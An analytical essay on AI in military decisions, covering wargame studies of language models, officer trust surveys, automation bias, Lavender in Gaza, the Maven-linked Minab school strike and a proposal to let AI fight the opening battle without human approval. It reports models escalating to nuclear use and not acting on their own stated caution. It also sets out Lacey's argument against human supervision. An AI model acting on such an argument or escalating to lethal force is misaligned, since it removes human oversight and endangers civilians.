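An earlier study, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), compared language models with 214 national security experts in a simulated crisis between an American carrier group and Chinese militia vessels near Taiwan. The experts, in 48 teams, advised the president on how to respond and when a new AI weapon could fire. In the second part of the game, the weapon killed Chinese crew members, and the teams had to respond to China's reaction. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o received the same material, and each simulated whole teams of players.

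For 16 of the 21 possible actions, a statistical test found no clear difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose them. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. Finding no clear difference is weaker than showing that the models and experts agreed. By this measure, more capable models were not more like the experts.

The models were sometimes more aggressive than people, but not always. In the first part of the game, they chose more often than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. But GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often when its briefing included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation. Payne oversimplifies the study when he summarises it as finding models "significantly more aggressive" than people.

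In the simulated discussions, players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the researchers told the model that they should. Lamparth and colleagues call the result a "farcical harmony". Describing every player as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change the decisions. An army that used these models to imitate an enemy general might therefore learn more about the model than about the general. In Payne's games, too, each model kept its style whichever leader it played.

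The researchers designed the game so that no action was best, so their results can show that models differ from experts, but not which of them reasoned better. The models are also several generations old, and Payne's much longer exchanges suggest that at least the discussions would be better now. His study did not test whether newer models can convincingly play a pacifist.

### Twenty answers to one question

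A colonel who asked a language model for advice twice might get two different answers. To measure how different, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, gave five models a version of the same crisis near Taiwan and let them answer in their own words. They collected 20 answers at a time to an identical question and compared every pair. Twenty answers make 190 pairs, so the inconsistency of a set is

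$$I = \frac{1}{190}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(1 - B(a_i,a_j)\bigr)$$

Here $a_i$ and $a_j$ are two answers, and $B$ measures how similar they are in meaning. To calculate $B$, each word is turned into a list of numbers that depends on the words around it, then the most similar words in the two texts are matched. Identical answers score 0 for inconsistency, and unrelated ones score about 1. In a separate check, the average inconsistency score was 0.08 when words were replaced with synonyms, 0.17 when sentences were rearranged and 0.37 when the meaning was changed. The researchers treated a score of 0.25 or more as a sign that two answers differed in meaning.

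All five models were more inconsistent than differences in wording could explain. GPT-4 was the least consistent, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent. Part of the inconsistency comes from deliberate randomness in how models choose words, which users can turn down. But even with the randomness at zero, the models tested this way gave different advice when researchers rephrased the question without changing its meaning.

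The score may overstate how much the advice differed in practice. One pair of answers from GPT-4 scored 0.73, among the most inconsistent results, but a president could reasonably follow both answers at once. Both recommended going to the United Nations and talking to the other side. One also recommended withdrawing a damaged destroyer for repairs, while the other recommended spending 200 million dollars on automated defences and letting crews use flares and sound cannons.

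People are inconsistent too, and the study had no human group for comparison. Twenty colonels would probably give twenty different answers, though one colonel asked twenty times in an afternoon would be unlikely to. Variation can also be useful, since Shrivastava and colleagues point to research in which inconsistent answers were a sign of a model's uncertainty. A staff that asked a model twenty times and got the same recommendation nineteen times would know more than a staff that asked once. The recommendation could still be wrong, because a model can repeat the same error every time.

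### What the models' words show about understanding

Payne credits his models with self-awareness because they described their own biases and limits, often accurately. In one game, Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of further escalation, then escalated sharply in the same turn. GPT-5.2 wrote that its awareness was not correcting its behaviour, and continued as before.

Officers also ignore their own good advice, so the models' failure to follow theirs does not prove that they understood nothing. But the written reasoning may not have influenced the choice. Payne had each model write an assessment and a forecast, then gave it both when it decided, so they could have affected the decision. He could test this by secretly replacing a forecast of restraint with one of attack and seeing whether the action changed.

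Whether the models understand what is at stake is harder to test. Claude and Gemini mostly discussed nuclear weapons as ways to gain an advantage. GPT-5.2 tried to spare population centres but never expressed horror. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. He also considers that the human taboo on nuclear weapons may be weaker than it looks, since nobody has seen whether it would hold under enough pressure.

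The lack of horror may also be because it was a game. People who play wargames know that no city will burn, and sometimes choose nuclear strikes for that reason. However, Lamparth and colleagues cite a history of American wargames in which replacing human players with early computer models made the play more "rational" and increased nuclear use. Those programs had none of a language model's knowledge of Hiroshima. If officers played Payne's scenarios under his rules and used nuclear weapons much less often than the models did, it would suggest that knowing about Hiroshima is not enough to make a model as restrained as an officer.

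## What officers say about trusting AI advice

In October 2023 Paul Lushenko, now a professor at the US Army War College, ran two survey experiments on what makes senior American officers trust AI. He defined trust as the belief that a technology will reliably perform as expected. He surveyed officers at the Army War College in Pennsylvania and the Naval War College in Rhode Island, many of them majors, lieutenant colonels, colonels or their naval equivalents. The armed forces will draw future generals and admirals from this group.

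### Oversight by a person or a machine

*US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) describes the first experiment. Four groups of officers read descriptions of a military technology that used AI. The descriptions differed in whether the technology made tactical or strategic decisions and whether a person or a machine oversaw it. A fifth, baseline group read a description that specified neither. The officers then rated their trust in the technology and their support for it from one to five.

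Such an experiment randomly assigns people to the versions, so the groups are similar on average in age, rank and attitude to technology. If two groups read versions that differ in only one respect, that difference probably caused any gap between their answers that is too large to be due to chance.

Trust was lowest when a machine oversaw strategic decisions, at 18.8 percent below the baseline. It was 10.5 percent below when a person oversaw them, though this drop is less certain because one of Lushenko's two statistical tests did not confirm it. If the baseline group had averaged 3 out of 5, these groups would have averaged about 2.4 and 2.7, a difference of roughly a quarter of a point in favor of human oversight.

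Support followed a different pattern from trust. Officers gave the most support to machines that oversaw tactical decisions, and they supported these machines more than they trusted them. An officer might want a weapon he distrusts because he expects the enemy to have one, so this gap is not very paradoxical, though Lushenko treats it as a "trust paradox".

### Nine features at once

The second experiment, which Lushenko (2026) reports in *AI, trust, and the war room*, used scenarios in which the US Army uses a technology in a large war against an equal opponent. The scenarios varied nine features of the technology, including its purpose, its precision, how many civilians it killed, how many soldiers it saved and who regulated it. Each officer rated nine randomly assembled scenarios from strong distrust to strong trust, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The effect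 of a feature is the average change in trust when that feature changes and the others vary at random.

| Change in the scenario | Effect on trust (0 to 1) | In points on the five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Most civilian deaths instead of 0–2 | −0.31 | −1.2 |
| Maximum instead of moderate precision | +0.11 | +0.4 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 | +0.4 |
| Full autonomy instead of shared control | −0.09 | −0.4 |
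| Gathering intelligence instead of strikes | +0.07 | +0.3 |
| High instead of medium contribution to the mission | +0.05 | +0.2 |

Officers trusted AI less when a person operated it manually than when a person and the machine shared control. Their trust did not clearly depend on whether the technology worked on the ground, in the air or in space, or on whether China had it too.

Civilian deaths have by far the largest effect, but that effect may not measure trust in Lushenko's sense. A weapon that kills a thousand civilians every time is perfectly predictable. Officers who gave it a low score were probably condemning the result, so their scores are weak evidence of whether they would believe its advice.

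The scenarios hardly involve advice. Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, but the officers read about a technology that performed tasks such as carrying out strikes or relaying messages. He argues that senior officers probably judge AI by similar standards at every level of war. He accepts that researchers who disagree could test this with scenarios about deterrence or ending a war.

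Officers' average trust was slightly above neutral even for fully autonomous systems, which scored 0.59, or about 3.4 on the five-point scale. One officer was more distrustful, writing, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." In *Trust but verify*, a commentary for a general audience, Lushenko (2024) also gave a more pessimistic account than these averages suggest, saying that service members question the merits of teaming with machines.

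There is less evidence from other armies. Lushenko cites a 2025 study by Miron and colleagues in which senior British officers weighed largely the same factors. *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence* covers surveys of students on Finland's General Staff Officer Course in 2023 and 2025. The surveys measured how acceptable the students found the use of AI in war, but an officer can find a tool acceptable and still not believe its output.

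### From stated trust to conduct

Surveys like these can show which features officers would ask for, or resist, when an army buys AI. They are much weaker evidence of how an officer would respond to an AI recommendation in a real crisis. Lushenko notes that his survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep officers would experience. Superiors may also order officers to use a system they distrust. The War College team that stuck to a flawed AI plan in July 2025 might well have given cautious answers in a survey.

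Automation bias is relying on a machine too much. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite good reason to follow it. Both errors have led to deaths. In 2003, American Patriot missile crews who relied on automated identification helped cause two accidents that killed three allied and American airmen. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that, by Kahn and Horowitz's account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified as civilian.

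In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, responded to advice. The participants were members of the public, not officers. They had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

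After receiving advice from an AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched their answers about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. If they are right, a short introduction to AI could make an officer more likely to rely on it too much.

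The curve includes both mistaken reliance on AI and sensible switches to correct advice. The estimate for the most experienced people is also uncertain, because only 25 participants answered both AI knowledge questions correctly.

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The last row of the table covers easier rounds in which participants could have noticed for themselves that the AI was wrong.

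| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Average stated trust in AI (0 to 1) | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Estimated chance of following wrong AI advice | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The cadets and the public reported almost the same trust in AI, but the cadets followed its mistakes less than half as often. A person's stated trust did not predict whether they would make this error once the researchers allowed for other differences. The cadets switched their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser that had "undergone extensive testing and training" as for one still in testing, while the public made almost no distinction between the two.

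Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education explains the cadets' better judgement, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets may have been better at recognising aircraft. A person who gets 52 percent right is doing little better than guessing, and so has good reason to take advice. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, though five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. The public had also taken the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

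The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of the easier rounds, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. This figure is probably much too high, because it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted that answer. But they counted 1,592 rounds for the public and 516 for the cadets, and the design would produce only about 1,560 and 524 easier rounds with AI advice in total. If rounds with agreement were included, a cadet who chose correctly, received the same answer from the AI and kept it would count as averse to algorithms.

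### A general and his chatbot

In October 2025 Major General William "Hank" Taylor told reporters at an Army conference in Washington that "Chat and I" had become "really close lately." Taylor, who then led Eighth Army, the US Army's headquarters in South Korea, said he wanted to make better decisions as a commander and make them at the right time. He was trying to build models to help with personal decisions that affected his organisation and its readiness. His headquarters also used AI for predictive analysis in logistics and operations.

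Some headlines claimed that a general was letting ChatGPT make military decisions. Critics pointed out that chatbots invent facts and tend to agree with their users. A commander who consults a commercial chatbot might also reveal secrets in their questions.

In Taylor's defence, he described using the chatbot as an adviser, mostly in running an organisation. Generals have always discussed decisions with people who don't share responsibility for them. But his remarks don't show whether the chatbot improved anything. To find out, he could write down each decision before consulting the chatbot, as Go players choose a move before checking it with a program. He could later compare the results of the decisions he changed with the results of those he kept.

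The tendency to agree is a serious problem for a commander, and human advisers had it before chatbots did. The historian Spencer Jones describes Douglas Haig's staff in *Coup d'oeil or coup d'AI?*, a 2024 essay collection from the British Army's Centre for Historical Analysis and Conflict Research (CHACR). Haig, who commanded British forces on the Western Front from late 1915, had an intelligence chief who tended to tell him what he wanted to hear and a chief of staff who was too much in awe of him to give much independent advice. Jones thinks this weak staff contributed to Haig's overambitious plans.

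Michael Neiberg of the US Army War College, another contributor, suggests telling the chatbot to be critical. Users can also tell it to play a tough boss or a sceptical journalist. When his students looked for historical parallels to the war in Gaza, they thought first of their own service in Iraq. A chatbot added the Troubles in Northern Ireland, the Allied bombing of Germany and the battle for Manila in 1945. Neiberg believes this made the discussion richer, but one class without a comparison group is weak evidence. The method also depends on the commander wanting criticism, which Haig could have requested from his staff without a chatbot.

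### Replacing the commander or the staff

Lieutenant Colonel Joseph Huitt (2025), in *Leadership*, was alarmed that a new Pentagon office planned to use generative AI in command and control. He accepts that AI can assist commanders but argues that it must not decide for them, because it produces false information and enemies can hack it. He cites an experiment in which researchers altered pictures in ways people would not notice. Image-recognition systems hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96 and 89 percent of them, respectively.

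The risk of enemy tampering is a good reason to distrust a machine's advice as well as its decisions. Huitt imagines an enemy tampering with the software that identifies weapons in drone video. A commander who had to approve the machine's decisions would then get false information and might approve a bad decision in good faith. Human approval would help only if the commander could check that information against another source, such as a scout.

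Huitt also cites the Soviet officer who refused to believe a false warning of American missiles. The crew of the Vincennes overrode a machine too, but they were wrong to do so. Neither case shows whether people are usually right when they overrule machines.

The British essays also argue for a human commander, but they rely less on the faults of current machines. Lieutenant General Jonathon Riley writes that a general who let AI make moral or legal judgements would still be accountable for the consequences, so better software would weaken his case much less than Huitt's. An unsigned essay on Napoleon and Wellington stresses courage and the ability to inspire soldiers. It concedes that a machine might learn to win, to protect its own troops and even to recognise the decisive moment, an ability close to the *coup d'oeil* of the collection's title. It leaves open whether soldiers would follow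 such a machine.

CHACR also asks whether machines could replace staff officers and let headquarters shrink. Large headquarters may not survive on a battlefield full of sensors, so smaller ones could save lives. Riley expects AI to make staff much more capable, provided it does not replace their judgement, particularly about enemy deception. According to the collection's introduction, more data is unlikely to make a bad commander good, because a rash one will still act on the first report that suits him and a hesitant one will keep waiting for another.

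Jones's history gives a reason to cut staff carefully. In 1914, five of the British Expeditionary Force's seven divisions had no permanent staff in peacetime, and command broke down during the retreat from Belgium. The army did not have enough trained staff officers until 1917. They worked without computers, so their experience doesn't show how many people a modern headquarters needs. But if a program lets ten officers do the work of forty and the army removes the other thirty, the headquarters becomes harder for the enemy to find. If the enemy then jams or corrupts the program, the remaining officers will have to do all of that work by hand.

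## Target recommendations in Gaza and Iran

A smaller staff also has fewer people to check what its software recommends. In *The Human-Machine Team* (2021), published under the pen name "Brigadier General Y.S.", the Israeli intelligence officer Yossi Sariel argued that armies were already losing too much time because people were a bottleneck both in finding targets and in approving them. Israel and the United States have since fought wars with software that helps find targets, and both militaries say that people still make the decisions. If recommendations came faster than anyone could check them, people would be making those decisions in name only.

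### Sariel's bottleneck and his study partner

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972, identified the book's author as the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. According to the encyclopedia article *Yossi Sariel*, Sariel wrote the book during a year of study in Washington, took command of the unit in February 2021 and resigned in September 2024.

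AllSides' *‘Lavender’* (2024) reproduces a passage of Abraham's article in which Sariel's remedy for this "human bottleneck" is a machine that could process enough data to propose thousands of targets during a war. Sharma explains that the idea is to connect an army's "intelligence factory", which turns data into targets, with its "fire factory", which hits them, and that armies have tried to do this for decades. Grunberg quotes a press article that says Sariel also expected a "targets machine" to find targets in real time with little harm to civilians.

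Suppose, with invented numbers, that software proposes 100 targets a day, aircraft can strike 80, and analysts can examine 20. The analysts then limit the number of strikes. The army could raise that number by hiring more analysts, giving them tools that find the right photograph sooner, or having them examine each target less closely, though the last option would weaken the check.

Sariel's other main idea supports careful scrutiny. He compares a person and a machine to a *havruta*, a pair of partners who study Jewish texts together. In a Talmudic story he retells, Rabbi Yohanan loses his study partner, who used to answer each of his ideas with 24 reasons why it was wrong. The replacement, the best student in the school, gives 24 reasons why each idea is right. The rabbi says he wants to die because he no longer learns anything.

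By this standard, a good targeting program would give an officer reasons why a building might not be a target, and the officer would challenge them. That takes time, which someone trying to remove a bottleneck wants to save. The same officer could have applied both ideas to different work, for example by challenging a program's reasoning while designing a campaign and reviewing its suggestions quickly once the campaign began.

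Sariel says machines can think, but he means only that they can do some of the things people do by thinking, such as recognising patterns and drawing conclusions. He writes that a machine has no ethics, does not understand context and cannot make sense of a complex situation without precedent. It might offer options on whether to go to war, but people would choose. He gives little evidence for the human-machine team. He claims that Garry Kasparov and the computer that beat him at chess would have been unbeatable as a team, but cites no games. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner probably adds little.

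The book opens with the gunman who murdered 11 people at a Pittsburgh synagogue in 2018. Sariel imagines a system that detects an unfamiliar phone in the building, recognises the man's face in the car park and warns the police. If such a system wrongly flagged a harmless visitor, it would inconvenience them, but the same mistake in a system that selects people to bomb would kill them.

### Lavender and the 20-second review

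Israeli intelligence officers, speaking anonymously, told Abraham that after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 the army used an AI system called Lavender to mark suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad in Gaza. *Israel's lethal AI* (Nover) gives a total of 37,000 potential targets. According to Fortune's (2024) summary of the investigation, the army had previously reserved assassination for senior operatives whom it had assessed thoroughly.

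Early in the war, officers had sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. In a passage quoted by Longreads (2024), one officer said people often served only as a "rubber stamp". He normally spent about 20 seconds checking that a target was a man before authorising a bombing. The investigation also reported that Lavender was wrong about 10 percent of the time.

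Checking only that a target was male would catch a case in which the program had marked someone's wife, but not one in which it had marked a civilian man whose phone records resembled a fighter's. If the 10 percent error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were not militants, and this check would have passed nearly all of the men among them.

One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or three weeks of ten-hour days. Assuming a serious review takes 30 minutes, 50 officers working the same hours would need 37 days. That is slow in a war, but an army could do it, particularly if it started with the most senior suspects. But an Israeli intelligence officer told Middle East Eye that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all", according to The Conversation.

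The Israeli military disputes this account. It told the Guardian that it has no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives, and that the tool is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said its analysts must independently examine each target and verify that it meets the definitions in international law. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) notes that the military calls the computer's output advisory. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) reports that the military also rejected "outright" the claim that its tools served a policy of killing tens of thousands of people.

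The dispute is partly about wording, since a database that ranks people by how closely they resemble known militants does much of what the officers describe. Otherwise, both accounts could be true, because an army can require independent examination of targets while its officers spend 20 seconds on it. One officer, quoted by Common Dreams as "B.", said that a person had to verify the target "for just a few seconds", which suggests that a check was required but was treated as a formality.

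The military could largely settle whether officers reviewed the names carefully by publishing how long they kept each file open and how often they rejected a name. If a tenth of the names were wrong, careful reviewers should have rejected about one in ten. A rejection rate near zero would mean the review was missing the errors, whatever the rules required. Without those records, the case against the military rests on consistent accounts from several insiders whom outsiders cannot question.

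### What Maven did in the Iran war

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. American forces used the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that gathers satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence in one place for planners. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) describes a video in which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrates the system. Maven identifies possible targets and moves them into a "workflow", a series of steps that ends with a commander's decision. Stanley said that people used to do this by moving detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

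Much of the time Maven saves is therefore time spent on clerical work, such as copying coordinates from one screen to another. The software also did work closer to judgement. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* cites a Washington Post report that Maven generated targets and ranked them by priority. Lyngaas's sources said that AI tools such as Anthropic's language model Claude sifted the data to flag potential targets for commanders.

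Anthropic had insisted on limits, notably on fully autonomous armed drones and AI-assisted mass surveillance. After it refused to give way, the Pentagon ended Anthropic's $200 million contract and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. AP reports that Anthropic sued, claiming unlawful retaliation, while the Pentagon turned to its competitors.

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, said in March that AI helped his forces "sift through vast amounts of data in seconds" and decide faster than the enemy could react (Common Dreams, *Question for Hegseth*, 2026). He also said that people kept the final decision on what to strike and when.

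His "seconds" are the software's search time, and the strike total is a measure of what aircraft, ships and missile crews could deliver. Neither figure shows how long a person spent on a target. The first day's total also does not show how much Maven contributed, because air forces planned very large opening attacks long before they had such software, though with many more people.

The best-known figure for that saving comes from a case study of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It found that the corps used AI to target artillery as efficiently as the best American unit of recent times, with 2,000 fewer people, AP reports. Some of those people only carried messages while others would have noticed mistakes, and a measure of targeting efficiency doesn't show how many of each the corps did without.

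### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, a city in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg article in Singapore's Straits Times. Reporters from Drop Site News found at least 156 dead, 120 of them children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026).

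President Trump at first blamed Iran. The New York Times (2026) reported that by 11 March a preliminary military investigation had concluded that the United States was responsible and that outdated targeting data might be the cause. Sources gave Reuters (2026) the same explanation, and The Washington Post (2026) reported a probable intelligence error on the target list. The administration has not publicly accepted responsibility.

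The school stood on land that had been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base. According to Just Security, between 2013 and 2016 the site was fenced off, its watchtowers were taken down, three public entrances were opened and the walls were painted blue and pink. The school also had an online presence for years. But the Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building as part of the base, and officers at Central Command reportedly used that label to produce coordinates without checking it against current images.

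Bloomberg found that at least one analyst had noticed the changes in 2019. The analyst's note went into a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, so the people who chose targets probably never saw it. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites a CNN story in which three sources said that senior officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence.

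NDTV cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. Those images would date from about 2019, which is hard to reconcile with a commercial image from 2018 that shows a football pitch and playground markings. Perhaps the military's images were less sharp, or they showed the building and nobody recognised it as a school.

Officials told Bloomberg that over-reliance on AI also contributed. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It did not, and they seem to have taken the lack of a warning as reassurance, a form of automation bias. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying its deficiencies, and that nothing shows its software was at fault. A source told Bloomberg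 that the company has since built tools to review the intelligence again and flag inconsistencies.

Palantir may be right that the software worked as designed. If so, the officers did not know what it was designed to do, and whoever trained them shares the blame. The officials also named two causes that have little to do with AI: the administration ordered an overwhelming attack, which left less time to finalise targets, and the Pentagon had cut the teams that protect civilians.

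Outdated databases can lead to deadly strikes even without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners mistook its location for that of a Yugoslav arms agency, and their databases still listed the embassy at its old address. The error at Minab was of the same kind, though AI may also have led people to believe that a person or a machine had already checked the target.

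The officials spoke to Bloomberg anonymously, and some may prefer to blame a contractor's software for what their own offices did. As The New Indian Express points out, nothing published establishes that an AI system chose the school by itself. It is also unclear whether Maven proposed the school or carried forward an existing entry, whether Claude handled that entry, and whether anyone opened a recent image before approving the strike. More than 120 House Democrats asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth similar questions in March.

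The Pentagon's report might answer these questions. Officials told Bloomberg in October that it had been nearly complete for months, but that Hegseth's advisers wanted to delay its release until after the November elections. The Pentagon said only that the investigation was continuing. A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks at Minab and in another strike.

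### Minutes for each target

The Pentagon does not appear to have said how many people reviewed the targets of the first day, but the time available for each is easy to calculate for any number. If $R$ reviewers each spend $H$ hours a day on reviews, $N$ targets need approval that day, and $k$ people must examine each one, the minutes each person has for a target are

$$t = \frac{60\,R\,H}{N\,k}$$

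The table sets $N$ at 1,000, the rounded total for the first 24 hours. The other inputs are assumptions: each reviewer does nothing but review targets for ten hours without a break, and sees each target for the first time on the day of the strike.

| Reviewers (assumed) | Minutes per target, one person checks | Minutes each, two people check |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 6 | 3 |
| 50 | 30 | 15 |
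| 200 | 120 | 60 |

At the 20 seconds per target that Abraham's source described, one person could approve all 1,000 targets in under six hours.

The last assumption is almost certainly too pessimistic for the opening day, because planners usually prepare that target list in advance. If 50 people had worked on it for two weeks, they could have given each target seven hours of work. The Guard base at Minab had been in the database for years, so the shortage of time in late February cannot explain why nobody corrected the entry in 2020 or 2023.

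A useful check might have taken little time. If opening a recent satellite image and comparing it with the target's file takes five minutes, checking 1,000 targets would take about 83 hours, or one day for nine people. Five minutes would probably have been enough at Minab, where the pitch and the separate entrances were visible from above, but it would not be enough to identify a clinic in an ordinary block of flats.

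More review time helps only if reviewers use it to check evidence from outside the database. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 entries are wrong. If reviewers compare every entry with new images and catch 80 percent of the errors, four remain. If they instead spend an hour rereading the database that contains the errors, they may sign off on all 20.

The harder case comes later in a war, when software finds new targets every hour. Twenty reviewers who take 30 minutes per target can clear 40 an hour. If the software proposes 60, then after ten hours 200 are waiting. The commander can limit strikes to the targets that people have checked, or find ten more reviewers. Cutting each review to 20 minutes would also keep up with the software, and it's the easiest choice because people tend to hurry without being ordered to when they see a queue growing.

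The software's role can therefore stay advisory at any speed if the commander is willing to leave recommendations unused. But someone still has to choose which 40 of the 60 to examine, and if the staff start at the top of the software's list, its ranking determines which 20 targets nobody considers.

### What commanders concluded

On the question of control, Hegseth told a Senate committee in the spring that "we follow the law and humans make decisions." Lyngaas points out that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on where AI may be used in the steps that lead to a strike. An officer who approves a target in 20 seconds would fit Hegseth's description of humans making decisions, but might not meet the separate legal duty to take feasible precautions before an attack.

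The Pentagon's case for speed is strongest for targets that move. A launcher that fires and drives away within half an hour will be gone before a staff can finish a slow review, and its next missile may hit a barracks or a city. A Pentagon official told AP that the department wants "functional battlefield tools" that help troops identify targets sooner and so strike them sooner. Some theorists go further and claim that an army that insists on human review will lose. These arguments apply poorly to a walled compound that had stood in the same place for decades, and a headquarters could reasonably require a slower review for buildings than for launchers.

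Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, was more cautious. He told a conference in Tampa that troops must be "very careful" about how they bring AI into the use of lethal force. He could imagine a future in which AI determines what to hit, but people would first need confidence that it would deliver violence only where they intended. His test concerns reliability, which engineers can measure, and a system that passed it would presumably need less review. At Minab, however, the missiles hit the coordinates that officers had given them, but the Americans were wrong about what was there.

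Other leaders of Bradley's command spoke mainly about reducing troops' paperwork. One of his subordinates, Lieutenant General Michael Conley, told Congress that during the Iran war, software "bots" had lowered the classification of top-secret intelligence within seconds so that drone operators could use it. This is a good example of saving time without rushing the decision, as long as the bots do not remove a warning along with the secrets.

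Lieutenant General Vipul Shinghal, a deputy chief of the Indian Army, told a conference in New Delhi that a commander who ignores an AI recommendation may lose the opportunity and have to explain why, The New Indian Express reported. If the commander follows it and it's wrong, Shinghal asked, "where is the moral buffer?" He said AI cannot provide one, because the commander remains morally responsible for the lives at stake.

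This pressure favors approval. Suppose an officer rejects ten recommendations, and nine were sound. His superiors may hear about the nine enemies who escaped, but nobody will identify the family that lived because he rejected the tenth. Officers who understand this will tend to approve recommendations, even if they distrust the machine and have plenty of time to check. A headquarters could reduce the pressure by recording good rejections and promoting the officers who make them.

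Shinghal advised asking what information the system lacks. In his example, sensors detect movement where only enemy troops should be, and the software recommends a strike without data showing that civilians are leaving through the area. The question would have been a good one to ask at Minab, where the American military had information about the school, but not in the computer where it was needed. Shinghal also said that even a system with 90 percent accuracy is too dangerous to use force automatically. Abraham's sources gave the same figure for Lavender, and if a reviewer approves every recommendation, the use of force is in effect automatic.

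Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads US Army Cyber Command, told an Army conference on 12 October that his command gives AI agents the same work roles as people (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). These agents are programs that carry out tasks in several steps. Staff watch them do routine tasks, and a governance board decides which tasks each agent may do unsupervised. The arrangement is still changing, but for now, he said, all of the work has a human in the loop.

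Ceder also reports that the AI teams check in with the human team every day. If that is the main control, people are supervising the agents rather than approving each action, which is closer to being on the loop. That may be fine for sorting network records, but the command also attacks networks, and a day is a long time for an attack to go without human review.

Eubank said that an agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. Six months is about 125 working days, so if checking the work takes a tenth as long as doing it did, an officer needs more than twelve days to check two days of the agent's output. The command must then employ about six officers to keep up with one agent, check only samples, or accept the output unchecked. Sampling works well when mistakes can be corrected later, but a sample of 50 from 1,000 targets has a 95 percent chance of missing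 any particular school among them.

In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposed what legislators should ask defence officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians. Legislators could also usefully ask for a test of whether reviewers notice civilian sites among recommended targets. In exercises, a headquarters could add known schools and clinics to a target list, with the same outdated labels as the entry for Minab, and count how many its reviewers reject when given 20 seconds, five minutes and 30 minutes. Airport security services run a similar test when they insert images of fake weapons into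 their scanners to see whether staff notice them.

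## The proposal to let AI direct the opening battle

James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, expects armies that make their weapons wait for human approval to lose the next major war. In *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 24 August 2026), he predicts that AI will run the first and most decisive battles with no human approving or supervising its decisions.

### One order for the whole battle

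His argument has four steps:

1. By 2035 at the latest, companies will have built AGI, which Lacey defines as AI that performs every cognitive task at least as well as people.
2. Combat between two armies that have AGI will be too fast for people to follow.
3. An army that pauses so that a person can intervene will be destroyed.
4. Commanders must therefore put their judgement into a statement of intent before the war, and the AI will fight the opening battle from it.

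In the first seconds of Lacey's imagined war, programs defend their own side's networks and attack the enemy's. Thousands of swarms, each with thousands of drones, then probe the enemy's defences. Some drones are there only to be shot down and report what hit them. More swarms follow and attack whatever the first ones found.

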